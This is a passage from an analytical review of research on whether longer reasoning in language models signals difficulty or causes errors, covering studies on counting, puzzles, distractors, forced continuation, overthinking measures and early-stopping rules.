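The strongest form of the common-cause view is that removing the extra tokens would not change the score. GIM rules this out for most kinds of problem, but it is nearly true for at least one task.

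In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a list, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Near its capacity, a model went from almost always right to almost always wrong within a narrow range of lengths.

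For 77 of the models, Dai and Fan could switch reasoning on and off. Reasoning multiplied the output by a median of 224, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. Sixteen of the models had used up their output allowance while reasoning. When the researchers quadrupled the allowance, those models could count a median of about a dozen more items, and the median change across all 77 rose from zero to one. A very long answer to one of these questions was therefore as likely to be right as a very short one, although individual models gained or lost a lot of capacity.

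This seems to conflict with Tomlinson and colleagues' finding that reasoning let GPT-5.2 compare the numbers of 0s and 1s in a string almost perfectly. Dai and Fan offer an explanation that may reconcile the two. Written reasoning works as a memory for anything the model can name and find again in the text. In a row of identical items, a note such as "40 so far" can't be tied to a particular place, so the model can't resume counting from there. A mixed string of 0s and 1s has recognisable stretches that can serve as landmarks. Three models that Dai and Fan tested on tasks with a running value they could write down, such as following a chain of pointers, handled loads up to several times their counting capacity. The extra tokens were useless for one kind of difficulty, and we can't tell from a token count which kind a model has met.

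### Puzzles on which reasoning shrank

*The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, found a case where the hardest problems don't have the longest runs, although they should if difficulty lengthens runs. The study used four puzzles that could be made larger or smaller without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles that number. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

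Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first used more tokens while their accuracy declined. Near the size where accuracy fell to almost zero, their token use began to drop, and it kept dropping as the puzzles grew. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most runs ended well below the token limit. The researchers see the drop in token use as a basic limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

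The Microsoft study found a weaker version of the same pattern. One task was to find the shortest round trip through 6 to 13 cities. Token use rose with the number of cities up to about 11 and then levelled off, while accuracy continued to fall. But on calendar planning, token use kept rising with difficulty and accuracy held up better.

If runs get shorter on problems far beyond the model's ability, token count becomes a weaker sign of difficulty, because a short run may mean either that the problem was easy or that it was so hard the model stopped early. These short failures can also distort a pooled comparison. If the earlier example included a third problem on which all ten runs failed after 3,000 tokens, the average length of a wrong run would fall from about 9,100 tokens to about 5,900, and the gap between wrong and correct runs would fall from about 5,300 to about 2,100, even though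 the results on the other two problems were unchanged.

Some features of the Apple experiments make the drop harder to interpret. The river puzzle used a three-person boat for four or more pairs of people, and with that boat it has no solution for six or more pairs, so stopping early on those instances is not a fault. In the Tower of Hanoi, the answer is a list of moves. At ten tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks would take about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks would take about 82,000, which is over the limit. A model might reasonably stop if the list won't fit.

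But this can't be the whole explanation. Almost none of the candidate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning were correct for eight or more disks. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens at the same rate, so the model had plenty of room to write the answer.

The models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before, and newer results look different. GPT-5.2 didn't cut its reasoning short at any problem size Tomlinson and colleagues tested. GIM includes problems far beyond current models, some of which every model failed, and average token use still rose all the way up the difficulty scale. That average covers many models, so it could hide a few that cut their reasoning short. But it suggests that, for most questions people ask current models, a problem the model can't solve is more likely to produce a long run than a short one.

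## The case that extra tokens cause errors

The stronger claim is that a model that gives a wrong answer after 20,000 tokens may have had the right answer after 5,000, and that the extra reasoning led it to a wrong one. On the common-cause view, it would have been wrong after 5,000 too. If the stronger claim is true, stopping sooner would save tokens and make some answers more accurate. This is compatible with the average gains from larger token budgets, because extra reasoning can spoil many answers while correcting even more.

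A model that reasons for longer may start using irrelevant details, or replace a sensible first assumption with a pattern that only looks plausible. It may also reach the right answer, then doubt it and change it. Researchers test for these problems either by varying the length of the reasoning or by looking within a run for the point where a right answer became a wrong one.

### Irrelevant details and misleading patterns

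In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. In the simplest tasks, each prompt opens with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2, but the prompt also includes one to five irrelevant statements about probability, or snippets of Python code, between the opening sentence and the question.

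Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code distractors. In its written reasoning, the model took up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then went back to the details. Models generally tried to use everything in the prompt, which helps on most questions but hurts when some of the details are irrelevant.

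Another version made trivial questions look like famous puzzles. In one prompt, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Models began applying the mathematics of the birthday paradox.

A third task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving the model eight or sixteen examples of real students largely corrected this.

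The last main task used logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, each person's job and house. Gema and colleagues ran each task in two main ways, either imposing a reasoning budget on the model or letting it choose how long to reason.

| Task | As the imposed budget grew | As natural length grew |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | All three Claude models got worse; the rest improved or had no clear trend | All but o3 and o3-mini got worse |
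| Counting, code distractors | All three Claude models got worse; OpenAI's three improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse; little clear change in the rest |
| Predicting grades, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; no clear trend in the rest |
| Logic-grid puzzles | Four models improved; five had no clear trend | All nine got worse |

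On ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Longer reasoning hurt accuracy on tasks that the researchers had built or picked to provoke this effect, and the effect varied a lot between models.

### Confusion as a rival explanation

One objection to these results is that confusion early in a run could cause both the length and the error, even across runs on the same question. A model that misreads one clue in a logic puzzle can run into contradictions, spend thousands of tokens trying to resolve them, and still give a wrong answer.

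How much harm this does depends on how the researchers varied the length. To study natural variation, they sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank. This design can't show whether the extra length caused the errors or the model wrote more because it had already gone wrong. The study's most dramatic result has this limitation. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest.

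For imposed length, the prompt set a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and told the model to use all of it. OpenAI's models used their built-in effort settings instead. Each point on the graphs averages every run under one budget, including the confused ones. If runs became confused only by chance, confusion would be as common under a small budget as under a large one, so it couldn't make the two averages differ. The objection therefore fails against the Claude results on the counting tasks, where something about the larger budget made the models worse.

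The length itself might not cause the errors. A prompt that demands thousands of tokens for counting two pieces of fruit may suggest a catch. Gema and colleagues also tried a gentler prompt, which named the same budgets but told the model it didn't need to use them up. The Claude models still got worse with mathematical distractors. With code distractors, Claude Opus 4's drop was smaller than before and Claude Sonnet 3.7 held steady. So the effect doesn't depend on telling the model to use every token, though a large number in the prompt may still hint at a catch.

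The logic puzzles are much weaker evidence. Accuracy fell with length in all nine models when they chose how long to reason, but it didn't clearly fall in any of them when the prompt set the length. Gema and colleagues take this to mean that models allocate their own reasoning badly. But the confusion account predicts the same result, because the long runs would be the ones where the model was already confused, and a bigger budget wouldn't confuse it more often. The text of the runs fits either explanation. In the shortest runs, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and second-guessed their deductions.

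### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, lengthened reasoning more directly. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. Because this happened in every run, whether or not the model was confused, the intervention caused the extra length.

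The researchers tested three small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Without intervention, the smallest scored 82.2% on GSM8K with an average of 385 reasoning tokens. When it was made to reason longer, its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The other models and tests followed the same pattern, with different peaks. When the researchers instead divided about 16,000 tokens per question among separate attempts and took a majority vote, the smallest model scored 10.1 points above its normal score.

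Their explanation is that continued thinking mostly makes the model's answers more varied. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which an answer is a point on a line. The model's answers spread out around one point, and the reward follows a bell curve centred on another point, a distance $d$ away. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\,e^{-d^2/(2V)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve.

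An archer who aims too far left with a steady hand misses every time. A slight wobble lets some arrows hit, but a large one scatters them widely. In the formula, the expected reward peaks when $V$ equals $d^2$. If $d^2$ is smaller than the variance of the reward curve, any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They conclude that the early gain in accuracy is an illusion produced by randomness.

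The entropy figures support the paper's account of the decline better than its account of the gain. The smallest model already answered 82.2% of questions correctly, and extra spread should hurt on those questions. Its accuracy still rose by five points, so it must have gained more on the remaining questions than it lost on these, and some of that gain could well be ordinary correction of mistakes. Entropy would also rise if the model were simply becoming confused, so the rise describes the decline without fully explaining it.

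The experiment shows that forcing a model to continue can make it perform worse. But these were small models that had already finished, and the inserted word implied that they had made a mistake. A model that generates 16,000 tokens without being forced to continue may be doing something quite different.

### Stopping at the first correct answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues left the model's reasoning as it was and looked for correct answers that it reached and then lost. They split each run into steps at the line breaks. They cut the run off before the first step and after every step, each time adding a sentence announcing that the model suddenly had the answer, which forced it to commit to one. The first correct prefix is the shortest part of the run, counted from the start, that leads to the right answer.

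If the model is still right at the end of the full run, the steps after the first correct prefix were redundant, which the paper calls verbose overthinking. It calls the case where the model ends up wrong harmful overthinking. In the main experiments, which used five models that reason about images, stopping at the first correct prefix would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The gain would have been larger in two text-only models.

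| Model and test | No reasoning | Full run | Stopped at first correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

Nobody could use this stopping point in practice, because finding it requires the answer key. It also can't do worse than the full run. A run counts as correct if it was right at any point, so

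$$A_{\text{first correct}} = A_{\text{full}} + H$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the share of runs with harmful overthinking. The gain in the last column is just the harmful rate under another name.

Lucky guesses can inflate that rate. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question, afresh at each of ten cuts, will pick the right option at least once about 94% of the time. It would therefore score 94% with ideal stopping and 25% without, and the measure would record harmful overthinking in 69% of its runs, even though the model was only guessing. Real guesses at neighbouring cuts aren't independent, which makes the effect smaller, but Qwen3's runs on GPQA averaged 125 steps, which leaves many chances for a lucky guess.

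Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should be a bigger problem on multiple-choice questions, but they found a harmful rate of 0.11 on those and 0.24 on free-form questions. This is a good argument against blind guessing, especially on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. It is weaker if the model has narrowed the answer to two or three candidates and keeps switching between them, because it can then reach the right answer without settling on it, whatever the format.

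The measure also counts the answers lost to further reasoning without subtracting the answers gained. Qwen3 scored almost 19 points higher on GPQA with its full reasoning than when it answered immediately, so reasoning corrected far more first answers than it spoiled.

Even so, some of the losses come from real mistakes in the later text. A second model classified the errors in 4,842 harmful runs on the image questions, and most were faulty logic or misread images, with few arithmetic slips. In one example, the model counted six bricks correctly, then concluded that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. In another, it correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

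### Stopping rules that need no answer key

If late reasoning does more harm than good, a simple rule for stopping early should raise accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the image models once their answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. With a limit of two steps, the average run shrank from 17.2 steps to 5.1, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. With a limit of five steps, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so the reasoning that these rules cut off was useful on balance.

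The paper also reports that the five-step rule raised the harmful rate from 10.1% to 18.4%, but that is hard to reconcile with its own definition of the rate. Under that definition, accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of runs that were right at some point. This share is 76.6% for full runs and 82.7% for shortened ones, yet cutting runs short can't raise it. The drop in accuracy is the safer finding.

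Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, define overthinking by what the next piece of reasoning is worth. They divide a run into sub-thoughts, which are self-contained segments that each arrive at an answer. Overthinking is any reasoning after the point where

$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{Performance}}{\Delta\,\text{Thought}} < \epsilon$$

Here ΔPerformance is the change in accuracy, ΔThought is the added reasoning (usually one sub-thought), and ε is a threshold. If ε is zero, overthinking begins when another sub-thought lowers accuracy. If ε is one percentage point, overthinking also includes reasoning that helps too little to justify the extra tokens. The definition uses average performance over a set of questions, so one lucky guess has little effect.

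On date calculations that require counting over hundreds or thousands of days, the large model Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 63.25% if it answered after eight sub-thoughts, 62.05% after nine, and only 52.87% when it finished its reasoning normally. This is stronger evidence of harm than the first-correct measure, because the model had to give its current answer after the eighth sub-thought, whether right or wrong. However, the researchers picked the eighth sub-thought after seeing the results, and some of the full runs may have failed because they reached the output cap of 16,000 tokens.

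The smaller Qwen3-32B scored 84.76% after eight sub-thoughts, 85.06% after nine and 83.84% when it was not stopped early, so its extra reasoning was nearly all wasted. The researchers attribute the difference between the two models to their styles of reasoning. The large model was an "Explorer", which proposed one answer after another and sometimes abandoned a correct one. The smaller model showed "Late Landing", in which it closed in on the answer towards the end and then checked it repeatedly.

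The two styles need different stopping rules. The researchers tried stopping each model after two self-checks in a row, a rule that requires no answer key. The large model's accuracy rose to 62.23% with half as many words, but the smaller model's fell to 68.90%, a loss of about 15 points.

### Answers lost more than once

Some harmful overthinking may be explained by "fragile correctness", a state in which the model favours the right answer but further reasoning tends to lead it away. In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher looked for this state in Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, by forcing it to answer at intervals during its reasoning. On 14.9% of 1,198 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the model gave the right answer at some point but ended up wrong. The share was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on the harder GPQA Diamond.

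The researcher reran those questions from the beginning. The model lost the right answer again in 46.8% of cases, far more often than on comparison questions. The researcher acknowledges that this could still be guessing, because the model will guess on every attempt at a question that is too hard for it, and some of those guesses will be right for a while. But in about a quarter of the reruns, the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it, which is harder to explain as luck.

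Another proposed test is to keep the reasoning up to the point where the model reaches the correct answer, then sample several continuations from there. If most end up wrong, the state looks fragile. The researcher replied that a lucky guess would produce the same pattern, since a model that can't solve the question will usually move away from a correct answer it reached by chance. Forcing the model to answer at that point many times would help distinguish the two explanations. If stopping there gives the right answer 80% of the time and continuing gives it only 40%, the extra reasoning is doing harm, regardless of how the model first reached the answer.

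The researcher also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict when it was about to abandon a correct answer. Stopping the model at the points they flagged raised accuracy on the affected questions by at most 5.2%.

### Effort settings that backfire

More reasoning can produce more wrong answers even when it raises accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with and without reasoning on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 12.6% to 22.4%, but it also raised the rate of false answers from 29.1% to 48.1%. If both figures are shares of all the questions, reasoning led the model to answer about 70% of them instead of 42%, and roughly three in ten of its answers were right either way. In GPT-5-mini, by contrast, reasoning cut the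 rate of false answers from 82.4% to 40.6%.

Some recent models score lower on some tests at higher effort settings. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro is lower at max effort than at extra-high, the next setting down, although Anthropic tells users that the model will spend more tokens at "extra" or "max" effort "to get better results". In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both did worse at max than at extra-high on the coding test FrontierCode, and Mythos 5 did worse at high than at medium on DeepSearchQA, a test of research skills. Anthropic also corrected that card to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than max.

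These comparisons hold the model and the tasks fixed, so harder problems can't explain the drop. But a higher effort setting also changes which actions an agent takes, and longer runs are more likely to hit a time limit or be cut off, as some of GPT-5.4's runs were on GIM. To show that the extra tokens led the model to break working code on SWE-Bench Pro, someone would have to test the code at each stage of the max-effort runs and find repairs that passed until the model changed them.

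## The case that length matters less than what a run contains

One run of 20,000 tokens may work through a long calculation and check it, while another starts five approaches and abandons them all. On the view that content matters more than length, a token count mostly reflects chance and the writing habits a model picked up in training, so judging whether a run is going well requires examining what it contains. Researchers have done this by sorting the steps of the written reasoning into types and by reading the model's internal activity, sometimes for early signs of failure. With coding agents, they can also check how early the agent edits and tests its code.

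### A model that rambled on empty mazes

If length measured the work a problem needs, it should rise and fall with that work. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly et al., 2025) tested this on mazes, where the work can be counted exactly. Each maze was a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls, and the task was to find a path from a start to a goal. A standard search algorithm called A* solves such mazes by repeatedly exploring the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The study measured each maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* performed to solve it.

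The researchers ran A* on 500,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm, and logged every operation as a short line of text. They then trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to write out such a log and then the path. On 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its logs roughly followed the length of A*'s logs.

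Palod and colleagues next tested the model on 100 grids with no walls. It found a valid path on only five, and the length of its logs was almost unrelated to the work A* needed. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The link between length and difficulty also disappeared on walled mazes of a different style. They conclude that length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation the problem requires.

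Empty grids are easy for A*, but this model solved only 5% of them, so they were very hard for it. Long, failed runs on problems with a low solve rate are what the common-cause view predicts. The experiment is still evidence against treating length as a measure of the work a problem requires, but the model is small and learned to imitate logs without ever receiving a reward for solving a problem. By contrast, GPT-5.2's token use rose in step with problem size in tests by Tomlinson and colleagues.

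For reasoning models on less tidy problems, the link between reasoning length and human solving time is weak. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same visual puzzles. The rank correlations for five reasoning models were between 0.16 and 0.30. Even at 0.30, human solving time accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how the puzzles rank by reasoning length.

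### Chance and habit

In the repeated AIME runs in Chen and colleagues' price-reversal study, run length varied much more for some models than for others. The 9.7-fold gap between two runs of one question came from GPT-5 Mini, while the largest gap was 2.9-fold for GPT-5.2 and 2.0-fold for Gemini 3 Flash. A run twice as long as another on the same question is therefore ordinary for GPT-5 Mini but about the largest difference seen for Gemini 3 Flash.

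The researchers also tried to predict what a question would cost before sending it, which mostly means predicting the number of reasoning tokens. Prompt length was almost useless as a predictor. Averaging the costs of the five most similar past questions cut the typical error by 23%, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro this method explained less than 1% of the variation in cost.

This makes length a noisy measure, though it could still be informative. The data from the repeated runs cover token use but not accuracy, so they can't show whether longer runs were more often wrong.

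Token counts vary even more between models than they do by chance between runs of the same model. Across nine sets of questions, Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which covers an older generation of models, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

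The meaning of an unusually long run also depends on how much the model usually writes. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts runs on MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short runs and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest tenth, only a few points below its best. The paper's explanation is that Qwen3 writes at length on everything, so a long run is not unusual for it. But these comparisons pool different questions, and the longest runs probably come from the hardest ones. Qwen3 may have been better at those questions. Either way, there is much more reason to doubt a run from DeepSeek-R1's longest tenth than one from Qwen3's.

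### Counting abandoned steps

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured how much of a run goes into attempts that the model later gives up. They passed the written reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own reasoning switched off, and asked it to redraw the run as a graph in Graphviz, a text format for diagrams. Each node in the graph is a step, and Claude coloured the nodes to mark failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is then

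$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

If the model abandons an approach that took up four of a run's 16 steps, the fraction is 0.25. "Failed" means only that the model abandoned the approach, so a run that follows a single mistaken approach all the way to a wrong answer has a fraction of zero. Claude probably wasn't just recognising the runs that were right, because it didn't have the correct answers and was the weakest of the models on competition mathematics.

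The researchers collected 16 runs per question from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek R1 and several open models from Qwen and OpenAI. The questions were 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and all 198 in GPQA Diamond. To hold the problem fixed, they compared each run with the average for its own question:

$$r = \mathrm{corr}\left(F_{ij} - \bar{F}_i,\; C_{ij} - \bar{C}_i\right)$$

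Here $F_{ij}$ is the failed-step fraction of run $j$ on question $i$, $C_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the bars mark averages over the runs on that question. Runs with a larger share of abandoned steps were correct less often for all ten models on both sets of questions. Length and the share of text spent reviewing earlier steps were less consistently related to correctness. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics, more reviewing went with more correct answers.

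Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, is a possible confounder. Nine of the models ran at four different temperatures, and a high temperature could have caused both the abandoned branches and the wrong answers. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran at only one temperature and showed the same link between the two, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Two attempts to show cause

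The paper then reports two experiments as causal evidence. In one, the researchers sampled 64 runs for each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond and kept the answer from the run with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME, this raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over picking a run at random, depending on the model. It also helped every model on GPQA. Picking the shortest run generally helped less, and on AIME it didn't help OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at all.

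This is good evidence that the fraction predicts success among runs on the same problem, but not that it causes success. Choosing among 64 finished runs changes which answer the researchers report, but not the reasoning in any run. The researchers also didn't compare their choice with a majority vote over the 64 answers, which is what most people would do with that many runs.

The other experiment does change the runs. The researchers took 80 wrong runs by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120B and located the first and last failed branches in each. They cut the run off at the end of each of these branches and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

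| Starting point for the new attempts | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

The figures are the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Feng, Kempe and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases what the model writes next, even after the model backtracks.

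One limitation is that all of these runs had ended in wrong answers. Deleting almost any stretch of a failed run gives the model another try from an earlier point, and that alone should raise its success rate. The experiment doesn't include the natural control, which would be to delete an equally long stretch that contains no failed branch.

The table does offer a rough substitute. DeepSeek R1's chance of success fell by 8.5 points across the first failed branch and by 14 points across the last, but between the two it rose slightly, from 20.9% to 23.8%. For gpt-oss-120B, the falls were about 8 and 11 points, with a change of less than one point in between. If most of the runs had several failed branches, the damage was concentrated in the branches themselves. (In a run with only one, the first and last branch are the same, and the comparison is meaningless.)

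DeepSeek R1 did nearly as well when the failed branch was summarized as when it was removed, so the harm seems to come from the full text of the failed attempt rather than the information that it failed. But for gpt-oss-120B's first branches, a summary recovered only 1.5 of the 8.4 points. The experiment is some of the better evidence that extra tokens can cause errors, though it supports that claim only for tokens spent on approaches the model has abandoned.

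### Predictions that settle late

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures the computation behind each token, not the meaning of the text. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (36 in gpt-oss-120B) and predicts the next token from the last layer's output. Researchers can also read a prediction from an earlier layer in the same way. For a word like "and", the early layers' predictions often match the final one already, but for the number after an equals sign, the prediction may keep changing until almost the last layer.

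The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens whose prediction settles late. Write $p_{t,l}$ for the predicted probabilities of token $t$ at layer $l$, $L$ for the number of layers and $T$ for the number of tokens in the run. Then

$$c_t = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{JSD}(p_{t,L},\, p_{t,l}) \le 0.5\,\}, \qquad \text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85L \rceil\big]$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. In a model with 36 layers, a token counts as deep if its prediction first comes close to the final one at layer 31 or later. The word "settles" is slightly inaccurate, because the formula counts a token as shallow even if its prediction comes close to the final one early, moves away and then returns.

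The researchers tested eight variants of four open models, counting effort levels separately, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. They sorted 25 runs per question into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with each group's accuracy, then repeated the analysis using token count. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio and −0.594 for token count.

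These numbers make both measures look stronger than they are for a single run, because averaging within five large groups removes most of the noise. The gap between the measures is also smaller than it looks, because a reliable negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one. The fair comparison is therefore 0.687 against 0.594. In 12 of the 32 combinations of model and test, a low token count predicted accuracy better than a high deep-thinking ratio did. The correlation with accuracy had the expected sign in 29 of the 32 combinations for token count and in 30 for the ratio. The five groups also seem to mix runs from different questions, so question difficulty could explain both correlations.

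The ratio also depends on length, because the total number of tokens is its denominator. In one of the paper's examples, gpt-oss-120B answered the same AIME 2025 geometry problem twice. The correct run used 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% were deep. The wrong run used 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% were deep, and ended with the model guessing 207 when the answer was 293. By these figures, the wrong run had more deep tokens in total, about 3,850 compared with about 710, but its ratio was lower because it also had far more tokens that weren't deep.

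Raising the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B also lowered the ratio, while accuracy went up. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that a model on high effort spreads its computation over more tokens, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that so many tokens count as deep that the ratio doesn't discriminate well by itself.

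### Half the cost of a vote

There is better evidence for Think@n, a practical method built on this ratio. It starts 48 runs on a problem, measures the ratio over the first 50 tokens of each, and drops the half with the lower ratios. It lets the rest finish and takes a majority vote. For gpt-oss-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, Think@n used about 155,000 tokens per problem and reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with about 308,000 tokens and 92.7% for a vote over all 48 runs. It reduced token use by 48% to 50% on every test.

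Most of that saving comes simply from stopping half the runs early. Dropping any 24 of the 48 after 50 tokens would cut compute by about half, and a vote over 24 random runs might do almost as well as one over 48. A better test of the ratio is to compare it with other ways of choosing 24 runs. On AIME 2025, the half with the highest ratios scored 94.7%, compared with 87.3% for the shortest half and 86.7% for the longest. Across two models and four tests, the half chosen by the ratio did best or tied for best in seven of eight cases. On these tests, gpt-oss-120B's short and long halves usually scored within about a point of each other, which is consistent with the view that length matters little. But for Qwen3-4B on HMMT, the short half scored more than ten points higher than the long half.

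Surprisingly, the first 50 tokens are enough. An average run in the AIME experiment had about 6,400 tokens, so the choice depends on less than 1% of the run, when the model has barely started on the problem. Using the ratio for the whole run gave almost the same accuracy. The early signal can't reflect a dead end that the model reaches thousands of tokens later.

### Building an answer, then checking it

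A simpler approach is to sort the steps of a run by what they do. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) split runs into paragraphs and had GPT-4o-mini label each one as one of 13 types, such as restating the problem, recalling a definition or verifying a result. Like Caldarella and colleagues, they made the model answer after each step to find where it was first correct. In runs that ended correctly, its first correct answer came on average a third of the way through.

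The models often restated the problem and recalled definitions before their first correct answer. Afterwards they did so much less, and a large share of the steps verified the result or announced a final conclusion. The rest of the run can look like a loop in which the model gives its answer, checks it and gives it again. Because this analysis covers only correct runs, it can't show whether wrong runs contain more of this looping.

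Belkhiter and colleagues turned the change into a stopping rule. They count the constructive steps so far (restatements and definitions) and the evaluative ones (checks and conclusions), and track

$$R = \frac{\text{constructive}}{\text{constructive} + \text{evaluative}}$$

When $R$ stays below a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, the system stops the model and prompts it for an answer. This saved 20% to 50% of the tokens on standard tests with little loss of accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a harder mathematics test, accuracy fell by 4% to 14%, so some of the checking that looks repetitive was useful. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately with two open models that labelled the same steps, and no humans checked the labels.

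Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, examined the reasoning of three open models on HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. They divided the reasoning into planning, exploring, pursuing a path, verifying, finding errors and backtracking, and report that a larger share of tokens went to planning and verification in correct runs. In the runs they compare, activities other than pursuing a path made up 80% of a correct run by Kimi K2.6 and 41% of a wrong one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the figures were much closer, at 53.3% and 48.3%.

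According to the paper's main text, the wrong runs used more tokens on exploration, as if the model kept looking for new ideas. In one of the paper's examples, though, a wrong run by DeepSeek V4 Pro used 94,254 tokens, against 18,599 for a correct one, and most of the extra tokens went to pursuing a path. These are different ways to fail, and a model could be prone to both.

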